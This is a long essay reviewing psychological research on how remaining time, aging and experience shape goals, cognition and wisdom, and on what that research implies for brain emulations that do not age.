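In ordinary lives, the longer people have lived, the less time they have left. An emulation that doesn't age might have as much time ahead of it after 300 years as on its first day. If people's goals depend on how much time they have left, such an emulation might never develop the priorities of an old person.

The psychologist Laura Carstensen has argued since the early 1990s that people's goals depend mainly on how much time they think they have left. Her socioemotional selectivity theory began as an attempt to explain why older people report better emotional well-being than younger people, despite facing more illness and loss.

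### From a shorter future to different goals

*Taking time seriously*, the classic 1999 statement of socioemotional selectivity theory, divides people's social goals into acquiring knowledge and managing emotions. Meeting strangers and learning new things can be awkward or tiring, and the benefits mostly come later, while time with a close friend is rewarding straight away. As people feel they have less time left, knowledge loses some of its value because they will have fewer chances to use it. So they spend more time with people they love and less with acquaintances. According to the theory, these choices also make them feel better.

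The claim about happiness could be false even if the claim about goals is true. People might turn to their families when time is short without becoming any happier.

### Changing the horizon without changing age

Researchers try to separate the effect of remaining time from that of age by asking people to imagine a free half hour and choose someone to spend it with. The options are a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance they seem to have much in common with, and a writer whose book they have read. Older people usually choose the family member, while younger people are more open to the other two.

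The researchers then shorten the imagined future by asking people to imagine that they will soon move across the country alone, or lengthen it by describing a medical advance that will give them about 20 extra years in good health. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz reported in *Influence of time on social preferences* (1999) that older people's preference for familiar partners disappeared when they imagined an expansive future. When time was limited, both younger and older people preferred familiar partners.

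The imagined life extension is the experiment most relevant to an emulation, because it changes people's expected future without changing their brains or experience. But the participants only said what they would do with half an hour. The imagined move is harder to interpret, since anyone about to leave their family behind has an obvious reason to want to see them.

Fung and colleagues also studied a real ending, Britain's return of Hong Kong to China in 1997. One year before the handover, only older residents preferred familiar social partners. Two months before it, younger residents did too, and a year after it, the age difference had returned. The approaching end of a political era may have been enough to change people's priorities, even though it did not threaten anyone's life.

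Carstensen and Fredrickson (1998), in *Influence of HIV status and age on cognitive representations of others*, asked participants to sort cards describing possible social partners into groups of similar people, to see what the participants paid attention to. Among people aged 18 to 88, the older ones relied more on how they expected to feel in each person's company. A second study compared young men of similar ages who differed in HIV status. HIV was usually fatal at the time, so infected men had good reason to expect an early death. Those with symptoms gave feelings the most weight, much as old people did. Their illness may also have contributed in ways unrelated to remaining time, because sick people need more comfort and practical help.

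Younger people's choices also resembled older people's shortly after the September 11 attacks in the United States and during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, according to Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*. They ran a larger test of the same idea during the COVID-19 pandemic, and registered their predictions before collecting any data. They surveyed Americans twice in the spring of 2020 and twice after vaccines became available. These are the percentages who chose the family member:

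| Age | April 2020 | May 2020 | March 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 35 | 66% | 65% | 58% | 51% |
| 36 to 59 | 71% | 67% | 71% | 63% |
| 60 and over | 77% | 72% | 73% | 71% |
| Number of people surveyed | 254 | 577 | 527 | 490 |

The differences between age groups were statistically significant only in 2021. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the first survey already found a gap of 11 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups, but that survey had too few respondents to detect a gap of that size reliably. Combining the surveys from each year gives a gap of about 8 points in 2020 and 18 in 2021. The standard error of that 10-point change is about 5.5 points, so the change could be due to chance. The fall of about 12 points among younger adults is less likely to be due to chance.

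The results also have a simpler explanation. The survey described the relative as someone "you have not recently seen", and in April 2020 many people were cut off from their families. Younger adults may have missed their parents without feeling that their own lives would be short.

Most of the real events in this research were frightening, and frightened people may turn to their families however long they expect to live. Reminders of death may also have their own effects, which are the subject of separate research on terror management theory. Asking people to imagine a longer life avoids both problems, but so far it has changed only their answers about how they would spend a hypothetical half hour.

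### The positivity effect

If older people care more about emotional satisfaction, they might pay more attention to pleasant things. In a typical experiment, people watch a series of pleasant and unpleasant pictures as if they were watching television, and later recall as many as they can. Compared with younger people, older people tend to remember more of the pleasant pictures relative to the unpleasant ones. Psychologists call this age difference the positivity effect:

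positivity effect = older people's bias towards the positive − younger people's bias towards the positive

Reed, Chan and Mikels (2014), in *Meta-Analysis of the Age-Related Positivity Effect*, combined 100 studies of attention and memory with 7,129 participants. They measured each group's bias as the difference between its scores for positive and negative material, in standardized units. The average bias was +0.13 for older people and −0.12 for younger people. The overall positivity effect was small, at 0.26.

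The effect was much larger when people could attend to whatever they liked:

| | Older people's bias | Younger people's bias | Positivity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to attend as they liked | +0.28 | −0.20 | 0.48 |
| Given a task that directed their attention | +0.05 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

The second group included studies in which researchers told people to expect a memory test or asked them to rate each picture. Reed and colleagues argue that such instructions override people's usual goals, so the difference between the two rows supports Carstensen's theory.

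Other researchers attribute the positivity effect to brain aging. Positive material may be easier to process, or the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, may respond less strongly to bad things in old age. Reed and colleagues reply that these explanations predict the largest effect in people whose abilities have declined most. In some experiments, however, the effect was strongest in older people with good control over their attention, and it appeared only when they didn't have to do a second task at the same time.

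Later evidence has weakened this reply. The effect can appear very quickly, which is hard to explain if people produce it by deliberately pursuing a goal, and differences in people's mental control do not reliably predict it. Comparisons with neutral pictures also suggest that it comes mainly from younger people's stronger reaction to negative material. When researchers let people choose what to experience, older people don't consistently pick more pleasant things. *Characterizing age-related positivity effects in situation selection* (2018) combined one laboratory's experiments on such choices and found no overall age difference, although differences were larger when the emotional content was more relevant or intense.

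The older and younger participants were typically about 50 years apart, so they differed in brain aging and experience as well as in remaining time. If having little time left causes the positivity effect, an ageless emulation with a long future should stay as sensitive to bad news as a young person, but if experience causes it, the emulation might grow steadily less sensitive.

### Whether a shorter horizon makes people happier

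Researchers have tested the claim about happiness by measuring people's time horizons directly. Most have used a questionnaire that Carstensen and Frieder Lang developed in 1996, which asks, for example, whether many opportunities await people in the future. If Carstensen's theory is right, people who feel their time is limited should be happier, and this feeling should account for much of older people's emotional advantage.

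Daniel Grühn and colleagues argued in 2016 that a sense that future time is limited does little to explain age differences in emotion. In *Revisiting the role of perceived time horizons in socioemotional selectivity theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge several studies in which people who felt they had less time left were no happier, and in some cases less happy, and were no more drawn to positive information.

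Carstensen, Yochai Shavit and Jessica Barnes surveyed 945 American adults during the pandemic, in April 2020, and found that older people still had better emotional well-being, although the virus was far more dangerous to them. This counts against the idea that older people feel better only because they can avoid stress. It is also a problem for Carstensen's theory, because younger adults in Jiang and Carstensen's survey from the same month chose social partners much as older adults did. Adopting older people's goals was evidently not enough to make younger adults feel as well as older people did.

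Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen (2022), in *Limited future time perspective is associated with lower emotional well-being*, added 156 residents of assisted living facilities to those 945 people. Contrary to their predictions, people of all ages who felt they had less time left reported lower well-being. Older people's emotional advantage was larger when the researchers compared people who felt they had similar amounts of time left, so feeling that time was short seemed to lower older people's well-being.

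Studies elsewhere gave mixed results. *A comparative study on mental health and adaptability* found that older adults reported less depression, anxiety and stress than younger ones during Singapore's 2020 lockdown. But *An age and gender stratified interview on emotional experiences and coping* found little age difference in positive emotions among Chinese migrants in Canada. The researchers suggest that language barriers and discrimination may have hidden the advantage older people usually have.

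In *What's time got to do with it?* (2024), Carstensen and three colleagues responded to the contrary findings. They argue that existing questionnaires measure how much time people think they have left, not how much they value it, and they propose a new scale to measure that appreciation. The distinction is reasonable, since someone can feel that time is short and despair. But people who say they treasure their remaining time may already be happier than others, so a link between the new scale and happiness would not show that a short horizon had made them happy.

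According to the theory, people with short time horizons also focus on the present. Chen, Growney and Carstensen (2023) tested this in *Thinking about time influences emotional experience differently in older and younger adults* by asking 190 people aged 18 to 94 about their thoughts and feelings five times a day for a week. People felt better when thinking about the present, but older people were no more likely than younger people to be thinking about it.

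Researchers do not agree on what counts as an emotionally meaningful goal. *Emotionally meaningful goals in late adulthood* (Fung and Fung, 2024), a review of research since 1992, found that studies most often identified these goals by a preference for positive over negative things, while others used a preference for emotionally close people. The two preferences can conflict, as when someone spends a miserable week caring for a dying parent, and a theory that counts either choice as emotionally meaningful is hard to refute.

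Few studies have followed the same people as their sense of remaining time changes, and some of those lasted as little as ten days, according to *Longitudinal associations between time perspective and life satisfaction across adulthood*.

### Three emulations with different futures

The theory's account of goals makes fairly clear predictions for emulations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an hour with an old friend gives an emulation 10 units of satisfaction now, while an hour of study gives it 0.2 units on each remaining day of its life. Studying is the better choice if the emulation expects to live more than 50 days.

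| What the emulation expects | Average time left | Value of an hour with a friend | Value of an hour of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be stopped after one day | 1 day | 10 | 0.2 |
| A 1% chance of being stopped each day | 100 days | 10 | 20 |
| No end | No limit | 10 | No limit |

An emulation with no expected end should therefore stay interested in learning and new people. But the value of study would be limited, because knowledge goes out of date and people care less about distant benefits. It's also unclear how much a longer life expectancy changes people's patience. Economic models commonly assume that it does, but Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026) point to a lack of evidence.

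The theory is compatible with this emulation keeping up its friendships. In 2021, more than half of the younger Americans in Jiang and Carstensen's surveys still chose the family member, although most could expect to live for decades. An endless life would also contain many smaller endings, such as a friend leaving for good. Before such a departure, the emulation might put that friendship ahead of everything else, as people in Hong Kong turned to familiar partners before the handover.

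The theory predicts that an emulation told it will be stopped after a day will want to spend that day with the people it loves. This could be a problem for operators who start a fresh copy each morning to work on research, because every copy would have a reason to lose interest in the work. A copy might feel differently if it regarded the next morning's copy as its continuation, but the theory doesn't cover that case. The prediction also applies only to a subjective day, since a day of outside time could feel like years to a fast emulation.

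The emulation with an uncertain end is the most unusual case. Ordinary people's risk of dying rises with age, so their horizons shrink. But if an emulation's risk of being stopped stays at 1% a day, it can always expect another 100 days on average, even after 500 years, so its horizon would give it no reason to become more like an old person.

People may not respond to uncertainty this way, however. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* describes interviews with people who might have inherited this fatal brain disease but had not been tested. The risk seemed to limit their sense of the future much as a definite diagnosis would, even though they could have assumed that they had a full life ahead. An emulation with a small daily risk of being stopped might similarly live as though the end were close.

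Nobody has tested the theory on people who expect to live for centuries, and the imagined medical advance added only about 20 years. Nor has anyone studied people who grew old without their horizons shrinking, as an ageless emulation would. In the best available evidence, people's choices changed when their circumstances did, and changed back within about a year in both Hong Kong and the pandemic surveys. If emulations respond the same way, operators could change what an emulation wants to do just by announcing a shutdown date, whether or not they meant to keep to it.

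## Aging tissue or accumulated experience as the cause of change

In living people, the brain ages as experience accumulates. If 70-year-olds reason more slowly than 30-year-olds or care less about excitement, the cause could be 40 more years of aging in their neurons or 40 more years of experience. An emulation could gain centuries of experience without its neurons aging, so it might keep a young person's goals, though the experience could still change them.

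The panel studies of values had similar difficulty separating the effects of age from those of the times people lived through. *Personality Development*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, reports that average conscientiousness in the Netherlands rose slightly between 1982 and 2007. A Dutch person who became more conscientious over those years may have changed because of age or because the country changed. Comparing 40-year-olds from both years would help with that problem, but it wouldn't separate the effects of brain aging from those of experience, because every 40-year-old has both a 40-year-old brain and 40 years of experience. To do that, researchers have to look for people of the same age whose genes, circumstances or knowledge differ.

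### Genes, surroundings and adult roles

Personality researchers disagree about why personality settles down in adulthood. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compare it with height, which depends on food but otherwise follows a biological schedule. Others think that roles such as work and marriage shape personality, and that a stable life then keeps it stable.

Twin studies can test part of this. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's score predicts the other's score years later much better in identical pairs, genes are probably helping to keep the trait stable. Researchers use such comparisons to split a retest correlation in two:

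retest correlation = genetic contribution + environmental contribution

*Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) combined 24 studies with 21,057 pairs of siblings, nearly all of them twins. For tests about five and a half years apart, the genetic contribution to the stability of personality was about 0.36 at every age. The environmental contribution was close to zero in infancy, reached about 0.27 by the age of 30 and then stayed roughly level. Genes therefore account for a little under 60% of the stability of adult personality, compared with about 80% in a 1993 twin study by McGue, Bacon and Lykken.

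If much of the environmental part comes from stable surroundings, an emulation could lose it on its first day, when its job, home and friends might all change at once. But the environmental part may also come from old experiences that permanently changed the brain, and a good emulation would copy those changes.

Twin studies do not separate aging from experience. "Environment" in these studies means everything except genes, so it includes head injuries and infections as well as experience. Genes can also work through experience, because people choose surroundings that suit their inherited temperament.

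That habit of choosing suitable surroundings could make personalities more and more extreme over centuries, for example if sociable people seek out company and company makes them more sociable. Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, tested this with Swedish twins aged 36 to 91. They found that people's choices mostly seemed to maintain their traits rather than intensify them. An emulation free to choose its surroundings might therefore stay more stable than one whose operators choose for it.

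Differences between countries provide another partial test. *Personality maturation around the world* (Bleidorn, Klimstra and colleagues, 2013) analysed online questionnaires from 884,328 people in 62 countries. Young adults generally became more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic with age. These changes came earlier in countries where people usually take on adult roles earlier. The timing of biological maturation probably varies much less between countries than the usual age of starting work or a family, so the result favours experience as the cause.

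The comparison has weaknesses. Countries where people start work early also differ in wealth, health and schooling, and the researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. The results also concern early adulthood, when the brain is still maturing. These results give a reason to expect an emulation's character to respond to a new role, but they are little help in estimating how much of the change after 60 comes from aging tissue.

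### Dopamine and hormones

Macmillan's textbook section *14.2 Cognition* links slower thinking to an age-related fall in the production of several chemical messengers, especially dopamine. Dopamine also helps drive the search for rewards, so its decline might also explain why the Dutch adults in the panel studies came to care less about stimulation. If so, an emulation with constant dopamine levels could stay as keen on excitement as it was on the day of the scan.

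The evidence for this explanation is weak. Researchers had reported a link between dopamine-related genes and novelty-seeking scores, but *An association study of DRD2 and COMT polymorphisms* did not find it in depressed patients. Even a reliable link would only help explain why some people seek more novelty than others, not why people seek less of it as they age. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that interest in stimulation fell fastest among Millennials, whose brains had aged least.

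Hormones change with age too. Oestrogen falls steeply at menopause, and testosterone declines gradually in men. Doctors can raise or lower hormone levels in people whose experience stays the same, so hormones should be easier to separate from experience than most aspects of aging. A trial of hormone treatment that measured values as well as symptoms could help show whether hormones affect values.

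An emulation's designers would have to choose its hormone and dopamine levels. If they held the levels constant, the emulation might spend 300 years with the body chemistry of a 40-year-old. This could prevent some changes that people ordinarily go through, including welcome ones such as becoming calmer.

### Fluid and crystallized ability

Psychologists distinguish fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which consists of knowledge and practised skills. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019) report correlations of −0.40 to −0.60 between adult age and reasoning, spatial ability, memory for events and processing speed. Age therefore accounts for about 16% to 36% of the variance in adults' scores on tests of these abilities.

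The contrast is clear in a study of 708 healthy British adults by Shafto, James and colleagues (2016), in *Age-Related Increases in Verbal Knowledge Are Not Associated With Word Finding Problems*:

| Age | Non-verbal puzzles (out of 46) | Telling real words from invented ones (out of 60) | Pictures named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 37.1 | 51.6 | 83% |
| 40 to 64 | 33.2 | 54.2 | 81% |
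| 65 to 88 | 26.2 | 54.3 | 71% |

Some skills peak in middle age. In research that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described in 2015, people in their forties and fifties were best at judging strangers' moods from photographs of their eyes, and this skill declined very slowly afterwards.

Overall ability should peak in midlife if knowledge grows more and more slowly while fluid ability falls steadily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 20-year-old gains 3 points of knowledge a year, that this gain shrinks by about 5% annually, and that fluid ability falls by half a point a year. The sum of the two peaks at about age 56, when the yearly gain in knowledge has shrunk to half a point, and returns to its starting level at about 140.

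If tissue aging causes the whole fall in fluid ability, the overall ability of an emulation of this person would level off about 60 points above where it started and never decline. But if accumulated experience causes the fall, the emulation's overall ability would peak at 56, like anyone else's, and be lower at 300 than it was at 20.

### Whether knowing more makes people slower

In *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), Michael Ramscar of the University of Tübingen and several colleagues propose that older people do worse on many tests because accumulated experience has given them more memories to search. Live Science's *The Myth of Age-Related Cognitive Decline* describes one of their simulations, in which a model became slower at recognising words simply because the researchers had taught it more.

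The argument is most detailed for tests of memory for word pairs. People hear pairs such as "jury–eagle" and must later recall the second word when given the first. Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, in *The mismeasurement of mind*, cite an average score of 78% for people in their twenties and 70% for people in their thirties. The loss was greatest on the pairs that made least sense. They explain this with a standard rule of associative learning, which in simplified form is:

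change in a link = learning rate × (what happened − what the learner expected)

"What happened" is 1 if the second word follows and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who has heard "jury" thousands of times, nearly always without "eagle", has learned not to expect "eagle". In the simulation, the link between the two words eventually became negative, so the model had to unlearn that link before it could learn the pair.

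Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people both have a learning rate of 0.3 and hear "jury–eagle" three times. The first person's link between the words starts at zero and rises to 0.66. The second person's starts at −0.3 and rises only to 0.55, so that person scores lower despite learning at the same rate.

If accumulated experience makes odd word pairs harder to learn, people who know a language less well should be better at learning odd pairs of its words. Ramscar and Sun's team tested 40 native German speakers and 40 native Mandarin speakers who had learned German later. Half of each group were aged 18 to 28 and half 38 to 53. The older Mandarin speakers learned the German pairs better than native German speakers of the same age, while the younger groups performed similarly. Older participants with doctorates, who had presumably read more, did worse than those without.

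The study's way of separating age from experience is ingenious, but its evidence is weak. Each group had only 20 people, and the older ones were about 44 on average. Their advantage also reversed on the hardest pairs, where it should have been largest if the theory were correct. The researchers suggest that people turned to Mandarin for help with those pairs, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. People who settle in a foreign country may also differ from those who stay at home in ways that affect memory.

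Shafto and colleagues tested a related prediction about words that people know but can't quite recall. They showed participants the faces of 50 public figures. Older people had more names on the tip of the tongue, but people with greater verbal knowledge had fewer, even after adjusting for education and fluid ability. The benefit faded with age and was no longer detectable after about 69, but greater knowledge didn't appear to make recall worse at any age.

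Reaction times can help to locate the slowing. Researchers often model a quick decision as the collection of evidence until there is enough to answer:

response time ≈ time to see and respond + evidence required ÷ speed of collecting it

In *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, people aged 18 to 36 and 64 to 75 decided whether strings of letters were real words. The older people needed more evidence before deciding and took 53 milliseconds longer to see the letters and make their response, but they collected evidence just as quickly. People with larger vocabularies collected it faster, which is the opposite of what should have happened if a larger store of words slowed the search.

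Studies that follow people as they age also pose a problem. In *A strong dependency between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities*, Tucker-Drob, de la Fuente and colleagues (2022) found that people who lost more fluid ability tended to gain less knowledge, or even to lose some. If growing knowledge were the main cause of the decline, people who learned the most should have declined the most. Ramscar could reply that good health helps people keep both abilities, which would hide a smaller decline caused by knowing more. Knowledge would then be only a minor cause of decline, which is not enough to make decline a myth.

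The most plausible answer is the one the psychologist Denise Park gave in National Geographic, that older people have fuller minds and their brains also deteriorate. Ramscar's work gives good reason to distrust tests that ignore what people already know. After 300 years, an emulation might likewise score lower at learning arbitrary associations even though its ability to learn was intact.

How much a larger memory would slow recall depends on how the brain searches. If it checked memories one by one, searching four times as many would take four times as long. If each step halved the remaining possibilities, searching a million memories would take about 20 steps, and searching four million about 22.

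### Hanson's argument that minds become inflexible

Robin Hanson gives a different reason to expect experience to cause decline. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he proposes that as systems adapt to particular conditions, they become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without changing anything else, from its architecture, which is the rest. As more content depends on the architecture, the architecture becomes harder to change, until starting again takes less effort than adapting the existing system.

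Hanson applies this to emulations in *The Age of Em*. An emulation trained for one line of work would build up skills suited to the conditions of its youth. When the work changed, a young emulation could learn the new methods more cheaply, so the old one would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson put retirement at roughly one subjective century, during which the emulation economy would double.

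Both figures are guesses about competitiveness. A retired emulation might still think well, enjoy its life and hold the same values. It could have lost its job for being only slightly worse than a younger rival, because copying the rival would cost almost nothing.

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire objects that the brain declines because of physical damage, such as the loss of neurons, which would not happen to software. He points out that programmers have updated the Linux operating system heavily for decades and it has become far more flexible. By 2015, more than 14,000 people had contributed to its 20 million lines of code. The code consists of fairly independent parts, so someone can replace a sound driver without touching the rest. Lemire thinks the brain works in a similar way.

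Hanson replies that systems like Linux last because their basic architecture still suits the problems people use them for. When a problem needs a different architecture, people usually write new software. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If an old system stays flexible, Hanson can say that its architecture never had to change. To make a firm prediction about emulations, he would need to identify in advance which parts of a mind are architecture. Learning a tenth language looks like a change of content, whereas giving up a lifelong way of reasoning might be a change of architecture.

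Lemire also offers an economic explanation for the inflexibility of older people. Someone who already earns a good living has less to gain from learning a new trade, and so may look inflexible while still being able to learn. An emulation could behave the same way without any damage to its brain, but its operators could reverse this by making retraining worthwhile.

### Networks that stop learning

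A more basic objection to Hanson is that brains are not much like hand-written software. A small change can break a program, while a neural network changes through many tiny adjustments and can often use old knowledge to learn something new. Artificial neural networks also let researchers study learning without aging, because a computer stores their connections as numbers that do not wear out.

Artificial neural networks have no tissue to age, but they can still lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), with a fuller account in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network's. Researchers call this loss of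 plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the networks got worse at learning new tasks, whether or not they remembered the old ones.

One possible cause is that some units get stuck outputting zero. In many networks, a unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Training can make a unit's input negative for every example. The unit then always outputs zero, and the error signal that would normally correct it is also zero, so it stays stuck.

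*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that standard game-playing agents lost the ability to learn when the games kept changing. Replacing their units with ones that also respond to negative inputs reduced the problem, but the agents still couldn't make good use of what they had learned earlier. There are probably other causes. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites research on both inactive units and the curvature of the network's error, which affects how useful each small adjustment is.

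The problem also depends on the network's design. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks, whose outputs are always weighted sums of their inputs, don't lose plasticity, but these networks can learn only simple relationships. Dohare's group remedied the problem in more capable networks by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to fresh starting values.

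These experiments show that a mind can lose its ability to learn even if its hardware never deteriorates. They don't show that human brains have the same fault. Brains use different learning rules, and neurons can adjust their sensitivity when they have been too quiet or too active. People also keep learning new jobs and languages after decades of varied experience, although *Prediction in the Aging Brain* reports that older adults have trouble unlearning associations that no longer apply.

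Nobody knows how to convert 2,000 picture tasks into years of human life. If brains do lose plasticity in this way, it could happen too slowly to notice in 80 years. Natural selection would have done little to prevent a fault that first appears at age 200, because none of our ancestors lived that long. Resetting units would be a risky treatment for an emulation, because rarely active neurons might hold memories or habits that matter to the person.

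### An unaging emulation

An emulation that accurately reproduced a healthy brain and left out aging would avoid the loss of neurons, poorer circulation and dementia. Lemire puts the chance of dementia at about one in three for people who reach 90. The emulation would probably also avoid most of the decline in processing speed and memory for events, because accumulated knowledge explains little of that decline. But an emulation of a 75-year-old would start with any damage the brain had when it was scanned.

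A mind whose tissue did not age would still change with experience. Its vocabulary would grow, its expectations about the world would become more fixed with repetition, and its character would respond to the roles it took on. It might also become reluctant to retrain once it was good at something. None of this requires damage to the brain, and much of it would be welcome.

The causes of some other changes are still unknown. Older people might care less about excitement because their dopamine levels have fallen, or because they have already had the excitement they wanted. They might answer more cautiously because their senses are less reliable, or because they have learned that mistakes can have bad consequences. In people who didn't age, the ability to learn might last indefinitely, or it might run out after 150 years for reasons we haven't been able to observe because no one has lived that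 long.

Researchers could use emulations to separate these causes directly. They could start two copies from one scan of a 45-year-old, let the first live for 40 subjective years without aging, and give the second the brain changes of an 85-year-old without the 40 years of experience. At 1,000 times human speed, the first copy's 40 years would take about 15 days.

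## Whether experience improves wisdom and moral judgment

An emulation that had lived 300 years without aging would have far more experience than any human adviser, but its advice would be better only if experience makes people wiser. Psychologists have tested this for more than 30 years, and most of their measures show little difference in wisdom between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

### Scoring an answer for wisdom

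In the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin defined wisdom as expert knowledge about how to live. They tested people's wisdom by asking them to think aloud about a difficult problem, such as what one could consider and do when a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away.

Someone who replies only that 15-year-olds must never marry gets a low score. A better answer might start by calling the marriage a bad idea in most cases, then ask whether the girl is seriously ill, has lost her parents or lives in a society where people marry young. Trained raters judge the answer on five criteria, using a scale from 1 to 7. In the version that *Wisdom and value orientations* describes, two raters score each criterion and the total is the average of all ten ratings. The better answer might receive these scores (the numbers are invented):

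| Criterion | What raters look for in this case | Two raters' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | How teenage marriages usually turn out | 5, 4 |
| Practical knowledge | How to talk to the girl and whom to involve | 4, 4 |
| Context | Her health, family and culture | 6, 5 |
| Tolerance of other values | Why she or her family might see marriage differently | 3, 4 |
| Uncertainty | What nobody can know in advance, and how to prepare for it | 3, 2 |

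The average of 4.0 is a good result. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* reports a sample whose scores on a similar task ranged from 1.8 to 5.1, with an average of 3.2.

Igor Grossmann and his colleagues use more detailed stories. Participants read newspaper articles about conflicts between groups, such as a dispute among islanders over whether to let foreign companies drill for oil, and letters to an advice columnist about conflicts between individuals. After each, they say what they think will happen next and why. Raters give each answer 1 to 3 points on six aspects of wise reasoning: considering other people's perspectives, expecting change, seeing several possible outcomes, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, looking for compromise and expecting the conflict to be resolved.

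Self-report scales take much less work to administer, since people just rate statements about themselves. One scale includes "I have overcome many painful events in my life", which older people are more likely to agree with simply because they have had more time to experience painful events. Foolish people may also rate themselves highly because they don't notice their mistakes.

Different wisdom tests often identify different people as wise. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) reports that correlations between wisdom measures usually range from 0.20 to 0.40, which is low for tests meant to measure the same trait. Each test also depends on its designers' idea of wisdom. Under the Berlin criteria, people score higher for taking values other than their own seriously, so someone who reaches the right conclusion but states it bluntly can still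 score badly.

### Wisdom at different ages

The best-known evidence that people grow wiser is *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (Grossmann, Na and colleagues, 2010). It found that older Americans considered more perspectives, allowed more for compromise and recognised the limits of their knowledge more than young and middle-aged people did, even though their fluid intelligence had declined.

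Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, then compared 225 people from Michigan with 186 from the Tokyo area, all aged 25 to 75. These are the correlations between age and wise reasoning:

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between groups | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Conflicts between individuals | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Younger Japanese participants reasoned more wisely than younger Americans about conflicts between groups and between individuals. Older Americans reasoned more wisely than older Japanese about conflicts between groups, but not about conflicts between individuals. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese people learn early how to prevent conflict, while Americans have more conflicts and keep learning from them. If so, people learn from the particular problems they face, and a long life with few conflicts might teach an emulation little about resolving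 them.

The American result also depends on which aspect of wisdom is measured. For conflicts between groups, age had a correlation of 0.37 with considering other people's perspectives, but only 0.12 with intellectual humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. For conflicts between individuals, the correlation between age and intellectual humility was 0.04. Intellectual humility showed the least sign of growing with age, though it would be especially important in a very old adviser.

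Glück, Jäger and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* that scores on the Berlin test rise steeply between the ages of 15 and 25, stay level until about 60 and are lower after that.

Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 98 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between age and wisdom. If scores follow a bell curve, the older of two randomly chosen people is wiser about 51% of the time. The correlation was −0.02 for the Berlin test and 0.11 for Grossmann's. Among older adults, it was −0.11 across all measures. The personality trait of openness, an interest in new ideas and experiences, predicted wisdom much better than age did, with a correlation of 0.29.

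Another meta-analysis was more favourable to older people. Darboh (2023), in *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, combined 52 studies and found that older people were wiser, with a larger age difference in wisdom about life in general than in wisdom about their own lives. But in Darboh's own tests of 344 people, older participants rated themselves as wiser about their own lives, while both age groups scored the same on the Berlin test, which measures wisdom about life in general.

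The choice of test can reverse the direction of the correlation between age and wisdom within a single sample. In *How to measure wisdom*, age correlated at 0.15 with one self-report scale and −0.17 with another. The top quarter of scorers on each of the four measures were no older than the rest.

Nearly all of this research compares people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could hide or imitate the effects of experience. The few studies that follow the same people are short. *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* (Wang and Cheng, 2025) surveyed 719 Chinese first-year university students three times and found their wisdom scores rose. Berlin scores also rise at the age of most first-year students, so this doesn't show that people keep improving after 25.

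The curve might also be flat between 25 and 60 because gains from experience cancel out losses from brain aging. An emulation that didn't age would then keep the gains without the losses. But these gains are probably small, because Dong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between wisdom and fluid ability. If the correlation is causal, losing one standard deviation of fluid ability would lower wisdom by only 0.07 standard deviations.

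### Learning from experience

People can live through a great deal without learning much from it, partly because they get poor feedback on their choices. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal never finds out how the marriage would have gone. An emulation could learn more if its operators ran two copies, one that accepted and one that declined, and let them compare their lives ten years later.

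Many wisdom researchers think experience helps only people who reflect on it. Oregon State University's *How people cope with difficult life events fuels development of wisdom* describes interviews with 50 adults aged 56 to 91 about events such as bereavement, divorce and losing a job. Those who had to work to make sense of the event were generally the ones who found new meaning in it. These were people's own accounts of their past, though, and finding meaning in a divorce doesn't necessarily improve someone's judgment about later relationships.

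Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2021), in *None the wiser*, tested the effects of adversity more directly by surveying 499 people four times over a year. Hardship did not generally make people wiser. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022) reports that people could sustain their wisdom by reflecting on social conflicts as an outside observer might. The researchers had no measurements from before the study, and one of them told PsyPost that growth might take longer than a year.

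People also tend to reason better about other people's problems than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this pattern after the biblical king, who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly. In their first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. Those thinking about the friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on wise reasoning.

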